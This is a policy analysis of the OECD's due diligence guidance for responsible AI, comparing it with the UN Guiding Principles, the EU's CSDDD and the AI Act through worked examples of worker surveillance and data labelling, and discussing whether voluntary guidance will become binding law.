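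The OECD guidance counts chip makers as suppliers but excludes the supply chains behind the hardware, such as mining and component manufacturing, and refers readers to other OECD papers on minerals and electronics. Petterson therefore slightly overstates its scope in *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* by calling it the only government-backed framework that covers the entire AI value chain.

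The OECD and the AI Act use "deploy" differently. For the OECD, deploying a system means making it available for use, which is part of a developer's work. Under the AI Act, a deployer is an organisation or person that uses a system professionally. This corresponds roughly to the OECD's user, but a police force can be a deployer under the Act, whereas the OECD addresses only enterprises.

### What the guidance adds for AI

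In Step 1, companies keep an inventory of their AI systems, set thresholds for tolerable risk and plan how to retire a system safely. In Step 2, they look at where the data came from, who will use the system and in which country, and whether it performs its task adequately. They also consider how it might interact with other AI systems, since systems that are harmless separately can cause harm in combination. Sales teams can flag risky sales for closer review before approval, much as they already do for export controls.

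Step 3 is the most detailed. Developers can check the quality of their data and the working conditions of the people who label it, have testers attack the system, release it in stages, limit how many outputs a customer can generate, and block particular uses or customers. A company that doubts it can train a safe model at the planned scale could first train a smaller or weaker one. If severe harm is occurring, or significant harm is imminent, the OECD considers it important that the company stop developing and deploying the system until it can manage the risk.

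Under Step 4, companies monitor performance in conditions similar to real use and share information about incidents with governments, unions and affected communities. Under Step 5, they publish information on the system's capabilities and limits, how they chose their priorities, and attempts to bypass the safeguards. The remedies in Step 6 include compensation, medical care, an apology and shutting down the system.

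Almost all of these measures are "practical examples", and the OECD cautions that they are not a complete checklist and do not suit every situation. Companies can therefore adapt the guidance, but it is hard to show that a company has fallen short of it by omitting any one measure.

### Thousands of customers, few suppliers

The developer of a general-purpose model may have thousands of customers and cannot examine each one. The OECD advises it to identify the general areas where harm is most significant, taking foreseeable misuse into account, and to start there. A developer might look first at customers in policing, recruitment and mental health advice, and leave those that use the model to summarise meeting notes until later. It should be able to show a credible method and progress against targets with deadlines.

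The OECD gives less help in choosing between a rare, very severe harm and a frequent, milder one. The company should monitor both and be ready to respond to whichever it "considers most significant at that time". Under Principle 24 of the UN Guiding Principles, by contrast, the company should address the most severe harm first. The OECD's wording would allow a developer to deal with frequent offensive replies before a rare reply that encourages suicide, even though the guidance uses a chatbot recommending self-harm as its example of irremediable harm.

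Customers have the opposite problem, since many of them depend on a few suppliers. The OECD suggests that they focus on "control points", companies that do business with much of the value chain and that regulators audit or soon will. These could include chip makers, developers of foundation models and very large online platforms. A customer checks whether the control point carries out due diligence, and can then spend less effort on firms further up the chain.

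The OECD claims only that this gives "some comfort", and it gives less now than when the OECD's committees approved the text in January 2026. The text cites the CSDDD, the AI Act and the Digital Services Act (the EU's law on online platforms) as examples of the regulation that control points face, but the EU has since narrowed the CSDDD and postponed much of the AI Act. A developer's own checks also cannot show what a particular employer plans to do with the model.

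The OECD accepts that a company may be unable to leave a supplier, because some chip makers and model developers are essential sources of supply. Under its guidance, a customer that cannot leave should record the problem internally, keep monitoring the supplier and revisit its decision when circumstances change. It may also want to explain publicly why it stayed. The CSDDD is stricter, because dependence on a supplier does not in itself excuse a company from its duty to suspend the relationship.

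Developers often have more leverage over customers than customers have over them. A developer that hosts its own model can withhold updates, support or access to its servers. It loses most of that leverage once it releases the model for download.

Investors can use their leverage before a product exists. The OECD suggests that they raise concerns with the company, file shareholder resolutions and, if that fails, vote against directors or sell their stake. It cites a coalition of investors that approached 44 technology companies without public AI principles and helped to persuade 14 companies to announce some. This success is modest because a company can publish principles without doing any due diligence.

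### The six steps in four instruments

At the start of each step, the OECD lists related provisions in other frameworks. The table gives the entries for the UN and EU instruments, except recitals.

| OECD AI guidance | UN Guiding Principles | CSDDD | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Embed in policy and management | 15, 16 | Art. 7 | Arts. 9(1)–(3), 17(1) |
| 2. Identify and assess harm | 17, 18 | Arts. 8, 9 | Arts. 9(2), 55(1) |
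| 3. Cease, prevent and mitigate | 19 | Arts. 10, 11 | Arts. 9(2)(a) and (d), 9(4)–(5), 50, 55(1)(b) |
| 4. Track results | 20 | Arts. 14, 15 | Arts. 9(5)–(8), 55(1)(c), 60, 72 |
| 5. Communicate | 21 | Art. 16 | Arts. 13, 53(1)(a) and (d), 55(1)(c) |
| 6. Remediate | 22, 29, 30, 31 | Art. 12 | No entry |

The OECD calls the lists "not an equivalency framework" because the scope and nature of the expectations vary, and it warns companies not to treat the guidance as a blueprint for legal compliance.

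Every CSDDD article in the table remains in the amended text on EUR-Lex, but some now require less than the corresponding OECD step. Article 15 lets a company wait five years between checks if nothing suggests a problem, whereas the OECD treats due diligence as continuous. Articles 10 and 11 go no further than suspending a business relationship, while the OECD still includes ending it. The OECD placed Article 14, on complaints procedures, under tracking, although a well-founded complaint can also lead to remediation. It left out Article 13, on consulting affected people.

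The AI Act column mostly lists duties for providers and omits the main duties of deployers, which are in Articles 26 and 27. An employer or bank that used the OECD's lists to find its own obligations would miss the most relevant ones.

The blank under remediation is harder to judge. The AI Act gives people rights to complain and to receive an explanation, but these don't entitle anyone to compensation or a new decision. The blank is therefore correct under the OECD's definition, in which the goal of remediation is to restore people to the situation they would have been in without the harm.

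But the OECD was less strict with other frameworks. Its entries under Step 6 include the Digital Services Act's article on platforms' terms and conditions and part of the transparency section in a Singaporean testing framework. By that standard, it should also list the two AI Act rights. The case for including the right to an explanation is particularly strong, since the OECD describes explanations as a way for people to challenge an outcome.

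### Worker surveillance and data labelling

The guidance uses invented companies to illustrate the forms of involvement. Company X sells software that analyses camera footage, emails and internal messages to measure productivity. The software can flag workers for fatigue, aggression or frequent negative remarks about their employer. Company A has reportedly been fined for union busting and for monitoring workers without their informed consent. It buys the software for a warehouse and uses the results in deciding to dismiss people it believes are organising a union.

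Company A causes the harm. The OECD concludes that X contributes to it, because X designed a product that was likely to do harm when used as intended, built in too few safeguards, and sold it to a customer with a bad record. Each of the four instruments has different consequences for the two companies and the workers.

| | Company X, the seller | Company A, the employer | What the workers can obtain |
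|---|---|---|---|
| UN Guiding Principles | End its contribution, use leverage over A, help to remedy the harm | Stop the harm and remedy it | Depends on courts, company procedures and other outside mechanisms |
| OECD AI guidance | The same, for example by disabling features or withholding updates | The same | NCP complaint against either company, with mediation if both sides agree |
| CSDDD, from July 2029, if the company is large enough | Probably nothing about A's conduct | End the harm and remedy it | Complaint to A; an authority can order remediation; damages depend on national law |
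| AI Act, mostly from December 2027 | Reduce risks from foreseeable misuse, instruct A, monitor the system after sale | Tell workers about the system, assign human oversight, follow X's instructions | Complaint to an authority; explanation of a dismissal based on the system's output |

The AI Act classes monitoring workers' behaviour as a high-risk use. Some of X's product may already be illegal, because Article 5 has banned AI that infers emotions at work from biometric data, such as faces or voices, since February 2025, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban probably covers detecting aggression on camera but not searching emails for negative remarks, because text is not biometric data. It does not cover detecting fatigue, which the Act treats as a physical state rather than an emotion.

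Neither EU law clearly requires X to check A's record before the sale. The AI Act requires X to consider how customers in general might misuse the product. Under the CSDDD, X would have a duty only if a court treated the flawed design as part of X's own operations. A might instead have to seek assurances from X as its supplier. Of the four instruments, only the OECD and UN standards directly address the decision to sell to a company known for union busting.

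Getting their jobs back is probably the remedy that matters most to the dismissed workers. If A is within the CSDDD's scope, an authority could order remediation from 2029, and the directive defines remediation broadly enough to include reinstatement or back pay. Until then, national employment law is likely to be their best route against A. An explanation under the AI Act could help such a claim by showing that the software influenced the dismissal. The union can take a complaint against X to an NCP where X operates or is based. The NCP can use the guidance to judge whether X should have refused the sale, but X can decline mediation.

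The OECD also describes a variation in which an academic institution obtains the same software to study productivity but then uses it to monitor its own employees without their informed consent. Here X does not contribute to the harm, because the stated purpose was unlikely to do harm and the customer gave no cause for concern. X would presumably still be directly linked to the harm, and so should use its leverage. The distinction is reasonable given what X knew about the customer, but it gives too little weight to the software's design. The software lacked the same safeguards in both cases, and their absence made the institution's misuse easier too.

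In the data-labelling example, the harm occurs upstream. Company Y is developing a system to detect a form of skin cancer and buys labelled images from Company B. Many of B's workers report that viewing graphic images has damaged their mental health, and B offers them no support. The OECD considers Y directly linked to this harm, so Y should press B to improve but does not owe the workers a remedy. If Y keeps buying and does nothing, it may come to contribute to the harm over time.

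In this case, the AI Act's data rules would require Y to check the quality of the images, but not the conditions in which people labelled them. The CSDDD covers B as an upstream partner if Y is large enough to be in scope, though a specialist medical AI firm would seldom reach the size threshold. If Y did, B's workers or their union could use its complaints procedure, and Y might have to seek contractual assurances from B or, as a last resort, suspend the relationship. The directive also recognises harm that a company causes jointly with a partner "through acts or omissions", which could lead to the same result as the OECD's idea that a link to harm can become a contribution to it.

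### Engagement, testing and enforcement

The OECD sets the highest expectations for engagement with affected people. Engagement should be two-way, in good faith and before major decisions, and affected people might help check datasets or take part in tests. The OECD accepts that a company with hundreds of AI systems may have to consult on broader questions and engage on individual products only in high-risk contexts. Omnibus I reduced the stages at which the CSDDD requires consultation, removing the requirement to consult before suspending a business partner. The AI Act imposes no general duty to consult the people a system affects, and an employer can meet its duty to inform workers without asking for their views.

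The AI Act is strongest on technical testing. It requires providers to test high-risk systems against measures they defined beforehand, and developers of the most powerful models to carry out adversarial testing. The UN Principles and the CSDDD do not cover how to test a model. The OECD describes many of the same techniques as the AI Act but sets no pass mark. A provider that complies with the Act will therefore have done much of the technical work in Steps 2 to 4, but it may still know nothing about its labelling contractors or its customers' records.

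The instruments with the broadest coverage have the weakest enforcement. An NCP can already take a complaint about X's sale to A or Y's purchases from B, but it cannot impose a penalty. The EU authorities will be able to impose penalties, but only on some of the companies and for some of the harm, and most of the relevant duties do not yet apply.

### Reception

The main criticism is that the guidance contains no systematic account of the harm AI does. OECD Watch had campaigned for a list of harms with detailed examples, covering human rights, workers, the environment and competition. The OECD instead took what it calls a "risk-agnostic approach to remain evergreen", so that the text would stay current as understanding of the risks changed.

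This is a good reason not to publish a closed list, but a weak reason to leave out well-known harms. The OECD's own article on the launch described low pay and psychological distress among data workers, the energy and water use of data centres, leaks of personal data, and deepfakes. The guidance could have included an open list of such harms. A company that wants a list can use B-Tech's taxonomy for human rights, but will have to look elsewhere for environmental harm.

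TUAC, the trade unions' advisory committee to the OECD, was harsher. In its statement *‘Risk-agnostic’ approach of new OECD AI guidance a missed opportunity for workers*, it called the guidance "little more than a collection of broadly available information". It objected that the guidance does not mention the many risks AI poses to workers and limits engagement to information and consultation.

Both objections are overstated. The example of Company X is about dismissing union organisers, and the OECD suggests an engagement plan that lets stakeholders "assess and monitor" what the company does. TUAC's criticism about collective bargaining is stronger. The guidance upholds the right to join a union but does not present collective agreements as a way to regulate AI at work, although such agreements can bind an employer in many countries.

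OECD Watch also criticised the guidance for failing to address governments as users of AI, and as potential misusers in repressive states. The guidance does mention police forces, courts and intelligence agencies among the customers a developer should consider. It also advises companies to avoid contributing to the use of AI against peaceful protest, and to consider leaving places where they cannot respect human rights. It sets no expectations for the agencies themselves because it is addressed to companies. The state duty to protect in the UN Guiding Principles partly addresses government use, but a worked example as detailed as the one about Company X would have helped developers that sell to police forces.

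Business at OECD (the organisation's business advisory body), the unions and OECD Watch commented on the guidance before publication. Whittaker, writing from the perspective of a law firm that advises companies in *OECD publishes Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, considered it useful beyond its intended audience of multinationals because it gives practical examples and helps readers navigate competing frameworks. OECD Watch also saw value in it and recommended that civil society groups cite it in complaints and policy work.

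The OECD planned to launch an online tool in the week of 29 June 2026 to help companies understand AI risks and compare national frameworks with the guidance. OECD Watch wants the tool's use cases to focus on the main risks and types of company. Such use cases would address part of the criticism without requiring governments to renegotiate the guidance.

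## Routes from voluntary guidance to binding duties, 2025–2026

The OECD notes in its AI guidance that due diligence expectations from the OECD Guidelines are "increasingly being integrated into legal requirements", but it warns companies not to treat the text as a "blueprint for compliance". It also lists policymakers, regulators and NCPs among the intended readers. Ropes & Gray's *OECD Publishes Responsible AI Due Diligence Guidance*, a law firm's summary, suggests that the guidance may inform compliance with current and future due diligence laws. These positions are compatible because a company can use the guidance to work out how to investigate a labelling contractor, while a court will still apply the statute. The guidance becomes binding only to the extent that a legislator, a supervisory authority or a customer adopts its expectations.

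### The minerals precedent

An OECD due diligence text has become EU law before. In 2011 the OECD published guidance for companies that buy minerals from conflict zones, where armed groups were living off the trade. The European Commission proposed a voluntary scheme for importers in 2014, but the European Parliament voted for compulsory rules a year later. The EU adopted the resulting law, Regulation (EU) 2017/821, six years after the OECD guidance, and its duties have applied to importers of tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold since 1 January 2021. Importers above set volumes must adopt a supply chain policy consistent with the OECD's model policy, manage the risks they find and obtain independent audits.

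Several conditions made this possible, and AI meets only some of them.

| Condition | Minerals | AI |
|---|---|---|
| A product that authorities can identify | Four metals and their ores, each with a customs code | Software that changes after sale and often reaches customers as an online service |
| A narrow point in the chain | A few hundred smelters and refiners, which auditors can visit | A few developers of foundation models, but thousands of firms that adapt or use them |
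| An agreed list of severe harms | The OECD's model policy, which covers forced labour, war crimes and payments to armed groups | No list in the OECD AI guidance |
| Earlier legal pressure | A US law of 2010 that made listed companies report on these minerals | The AI Act, which has its own requirements |

The closest parallel with minerals due diligence is the focus on a narrow point in the supply chain. The OECD's advice that AI customers concentrate on "control points" follows the same logic as auditing smelters, although an audit of a model developer reveals much less about its customers than a smelter audit reveals about the ore.

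The order of events is a bigger obstacle. When the EU legislated on minerals, the OECD text already existed and companies already used it to comply with the US law, so the EU could refer to it. With AI, the EU legislated first. A new regulation based on the OECD AI guidance would have to fit around the AI Act and the CSDDD, both of which the EU has just cut back or postponed. Even at the pace of the minerals rules, such a regulation would not bind companies until about 2036.

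Other legislators are moving towards binding rules on AI. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights' *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025) lists the EU's AI Act, South Korea's AI Framework Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI. It also points out gaps in these laws. The convention lets each country decide how far to apply its measures to private companies not acting for the state, and the AI Act allows companies to export systems banned in the EU. These laws show that governments are willing to regulate AI, but not that they will adopt the OECD's method of due diligence across the whole value chain.

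### National laws and Commission guidelines under the CSDDD

The CSDDD already contains most of the OECD's six steps, so the AI guidance could influence how authorities interpret it without new legislation. The amended directive entered into force on 18 March 2026, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *EU* (2026), and member states have until July 2028 to pass their own laws. The same notice presents advice from the Danish Institute for Human Rights, which uses the UN Guiding Principles and the OECD Guidelines to interpret the new text.

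In September 2026, Luxembourg still had this work to do. woxx's *« Il faut assurer l'effectivité de la directive »* (2026) reported that the national human rights commission and a coalition campaigning for a due diligence law presented ten recommendations that month and warned that a minimal version of the directive would not be enough. A law firm's analysis had found that existing Luxembourg law could not guarantee a working system of civil liability.

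Rühl (2026), in *The King is Dead, Long Live the King*, makes the same case for the whole EU. Omnibus I no longer requires member states to create a liability rule, but they remain free to do so. Rühl argues that they should, and that they should make sure victims can bring claims in European courts. This choice may matter more to a data worker abroad than anything in the OECD AI guidance.

The European Commission's planned CSDDD guidelines could give the OECD text a more direct influence on companies' legal duties. Covington's *European Commission Seeks Public Input on CSDDD Guidelines* (2026) reported that the Commission planned to adopt them in the first quarter of 2027. They will cover the due diligence process, risk factors, model contract clauses and penalties, among other subjects. Although the guidelines are not binding, Covington expects them to shape what supervisory authorities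 and courts require. If the Commission told companies to follow the OECD AI guidance when assessing AI suppliers, an authority could treat failure to do so as evidence that a company had not taken the "appropriate" measures the law requires.

The Commission has given little sign that it will do this. Accountancy Europe's consultation response, *Open Public Consultation on the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive Guidelines* (2026), reproduces the Commission's questions. The questions on finding risks, setting priorities, purchasing, contracts and outside verification do not mention the OECD AI guidance. They cover digital technology mainly as a tool for due diligence, such as satellite monitoring of suppliers. The minerals precedent does appear in the definition of conflict-affected and high-risk areas, which the Commission takes from Regulation 2017/821.

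Sector-specific guidelines would be the natural place for AI. Linklaters' *EU CSDDD* notes that OECD sector guidance preceded them as soft law. Proposals in two consultation responses would also help. The Institute for Human Rights and Business (IHRB, 2026) wants the guidelines firmly anchored to the UN Guiding Principles and the OECD Guidelines. The Business and Human Rights Centre's *Open Public Consultation on the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive (CSDDD) Guidelines* (2026) asks for an open list of example harms, including restrictions on free expression and association through surveillance technology. It also asks the Commission to make clear that companies must rank harms by severity, not by how much influence the companies have over them. An open list would supply what the OECD left out and help with rights that the directive's annex does not name.

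None of this would extend the directive to customers' use of AI, because guidelines cannot change the definition of the chain of activities. Pressure from the United States and China could also weaken due diligence, particularly on AI, because many of the largest AI suppliers are American or Chinese. García Esteban (2026), in *EU Trade Deals Must Uphold The Due Diligence Rules Europe Passed*, points out that the EU undertook in its Turnberry trade deal with the United States to ensure that the CSDDD does not unduly restrict transatlantic trade. New Chinese rules restrict the supply chain information that European companies need. García Esteban sees better prospects in Malaysia, the Philippines and Thailand, which are negotiating trade agreements with the EU while adopting forced labour bans and due diligence laws.

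### Complaints to National Contact Points

NCPs need no new law to use the AI guidance, and neither does a complainant who wants to cite it.

An earlier case about surveillance software shows what such a complaint can achieve. In 2013 the London campaign group Privacy International and several other organisations complained to the British NCP about Gamma International, a company linked to FinFisher, a program for secretly monitoring computers and phones. They alleged that Bahrain had used FinFisher against activists. The parties reached no settlement. In its 2015 final statement, the NCP did not find enough evidence that Gamma had supplied Bahrain, but it concluded that the company lacked the human rights policy and due diligence that the Guidelines call for, and it recommended changes.

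The complainants therefore succeeded on Gamma's procedures but failed on the harm. Complaints about AI are likely to have similar results, because outsiders can often see that a company has published no policy or assessment but can seldom prove which system a customer used or what it did. The AI guidance should make the procedural part easier, because the complainants in 2013 had only general wording on due diligence, while a union could now cite the OECD's example of a seller that ignores a customer's record of union busting.

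The outcome would still be a non-binding statement, and the activists in the Gamma case received no award. A finding can have further effect only if someone else acts on it, for instance if a public buyer excludes the company or an export authority refuses a licence.

### Purchasing and contracts

A buyer can make a voluntary standard binding on a supplier by writing it into the contract. Governments are well placed to do this because they buy AI for policing, welfare, health and the courts, services that people usually cannot opt out of.

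The UN Working Group, which received more than 75 written submissions, found that governments make little use of this power. Public buyers often lack the time and the technical and human rights knowledge to question a vendor's claims. Purchases often lack transparency, especially in defence and intelligence. The Working Group also found that buyers pay little attention to the exploitation of workers who help build the systems.

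Chile's standard tender documents for AI include requests for measures of statistical fairness, extra data protection and an analysis of bias. The EU drafted model clauses for public buyers of AI in 2023. These documents are useful models, but they concentrate on the system's performance. A buyer that wanted to apply the OECD guidance would also have to ask about data-labelling contractors, complaints procedures and remediation.

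Private companies were not much further ahead, and many told the Working Group that they were at an early stage of identifying how the AI they buy affects human rights. The Working Group recommends that companies act together to gain leverage over large developers. It also suggests that they require documentation to help explain a system's decisions, and that transparency take precedence over trade secrets where the risk to human rights is high. A developer with three or four competitors and thousands of customers has little reason to accept the transparency term unless a very large buyer insists.

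Collective agreements are another kind of contract, which the OECD guidance neglects. In 2021 the delivery company Just Eat signed an agreement in Spain that gave workers rights to information about algorithms and set up a commission to supervise changes to them. Workers are parties to such an agreement through their union, whereas a job applicant rejected by a hiring tool is normally not a party to the contract between the employer and the developer and cannot enforce it.

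### What voluntary reporting shows

The OECD also runs a voluntary reporting scheme for the Hiroshima code of conduct, which the G7 drew up for developers of advanced AI. Organisations describe their practices, such as how they identify risks, handle incidents and label AI-generated content, and the OECD publishes the reports.

*Inside AI risk management* (Rendtorff-Smith, Choi and Russo, 2026) records 25 reports published by organisations in 2025 and 31 more submitted between June and September 2026. The OECD had meanwhile simplified the form, added tick-box answers and opened the scheme to more of the value chain, including smaller firms, so the increase may reflect the easier form as much as any change in companies' attitudes. The numbers are still small for an industry with thousands of developers and suppliers. Companies face no penalty for not reporting, and those that report choose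 how to describe themselves.

The scheme could still help legislators introduce binding rules. If they wanted to make reporting compulsory, they could use a questionnaire that has already been tested, and its tick-box answers make companies easier to compare. But its seven themes follow the Hiroshima code rather than the OECD's six due diligence steps, so a complete report would not show that a company had carried out due diligence as the OECD defines it.

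Investors could reward companies that report well if they could identify them. Caira, Fitzjohn-Sykes, Fehlinger and colleagues (2026) write in *Investors matter for the future of trustworthy AI. Are they ready?* that AI companies received 61% of all venture capital in 2025, but investors had no common disclosure framework or comparable indicators for judging whether these companies were trustworthy. This weakens one of the OECD's main arguments for its guidance, that responsible companies will find it easier to raise money and win customers.

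### UN work for lawmakers

The UN human rights office has concentrated on what governments should do. Its B-Tech project produced a guide for legislators, the UNGPs Compass, which draws on Ebert (2024), in *Fostering Business Respect for Human Rights in AI Governance and Beyond*. CADE's *UNGPs Compass for tech regulation*, a summary by a civil society project on digital policy, sets out four stages:

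1. Define the problem and what regulation should achieve.
2. Look for gaps in existing law, including data protection, labour, company and cybercrime law, and check whether that law works in practice.
3. Choose a "smart mix" of legal and voluntary measures, such as due diligence duties, liability rules, audits and industry standards.
4. Design oversight and accountability.

For AI hiring tools, the second stage would show that discrimination law already covers biased rejections, but that applicants seldom know a tool was involved. Lawmakers might then need only to create a duty to inform applicants and improve access to evidence. For data labelling abroad, it would probably reveal a gap that only a supply chain law could fill. Under the Compass, legislators should also distinguish between companies that cause harm, contribute to it or are directly linked to it. The AI Act's division into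 providers and deployers does not make this distinction.

In June 2026, the UN human rights office published a report on due diligence for AI, mainly about states' own obligations. It recommends that governments assess AI systems continuously, look for harm that builds up across whole groups, and refrain from using AI in areas such as policing, border control and welfare where they cannot effectively reduce the risks, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* (2026). The office also calls for due diligence requirements for companies throughout the AI supply chain, including data brokers and infrastructure providers, according to CADE's *UN rights office calls for stronger human rights checks on AI systems*. This goes further than the EU, whose CSDDD excludes most smaller companies. But the report is advice to governments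 and creates no duty for any company.

B-Tech has also been working on a guide to human rights due diligence for individual products. The guide would help the engineers and product managers who make design decisions, whereas the UN Guiding Principles are written for whole companies. It was still unfinished in July 2026, when Research ICT Africa's *Human Rights at the drawing board* (2026) referred to its "ongoing development" after a panel on the subject in Geneva.

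### The dispute over binding rules

The UN Working Group and the UN human rights office both want governments to require due diligence by law. Their best argument is that voluntary standards mostly influence companies that already want to follow them, while the people at risk cannot choose which company's system assesses them. The Working Group would also shift the burden of proof for harm from AI onto companies and public authorities. This would address the problem that defeated part of the Gamma complaint, because the company holds the records a victim would need to prove harm. The low take-up of the Hiroshima scheme supports making due diligence mandatory, but it does not show which duties would work. A badly designed law could lead companies to fill in questionnaires without changing their conduct.

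The OECD defends a voluntary, interoperable standard that companies can use alongside different national rules. A developer may train a model in one country, buy labelled data in a second and sell in 50 others, and no single law will cover all of them. The OECD presents its guidance as an internationally agreed tool backed by governments. Such a tool can reach countries that would never copy an EU directive, and it is easier to revise than a law. The delays to the AI Act, whose technical standards were not ready in time, show the risk of setting deadlines before settling the details. These are strong reasons to have a common voluntary text, but they do not count against making parts of it binding. The minerals guidance has kept its international role since the EU wrote it into law.

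Pria Chetty, the executive director of Research ICT Africa, puts more weight on existing regulators. At the Geneva panel she argued that those closest to people's daily lives "carry obligations they have yet to claim". She called on data protection authorities to set clear limits on data collection, and on competition authorities to examine how AI affects local workers. An OECD representative on the same panel also saw the problem as one of implementation and enforcement, but was referring to the UN and OECD standards.

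Regulators and courts can act quickly under existing law, without relying on the AI Act. In 2022, Denmark's data protection authority suspended the use of Google's Chromebooks and Workspace software in one municipality's schools because of the risk to pupils' data. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, that producing a credit score can count as an automated decision under data protection law if a lender relies heavily on the score.

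This approach works best where the harm involves personal data, discrimination or employment, and where the victim and the regulator are in the same country. A Danish regulator could protect Danish pupils, but it has no comparable power over what a labelling contractor pays its staff in Kenya or a developer's decision to sell to a repressive police force. Addressing those problems would require a new law or a wider CSDDD.
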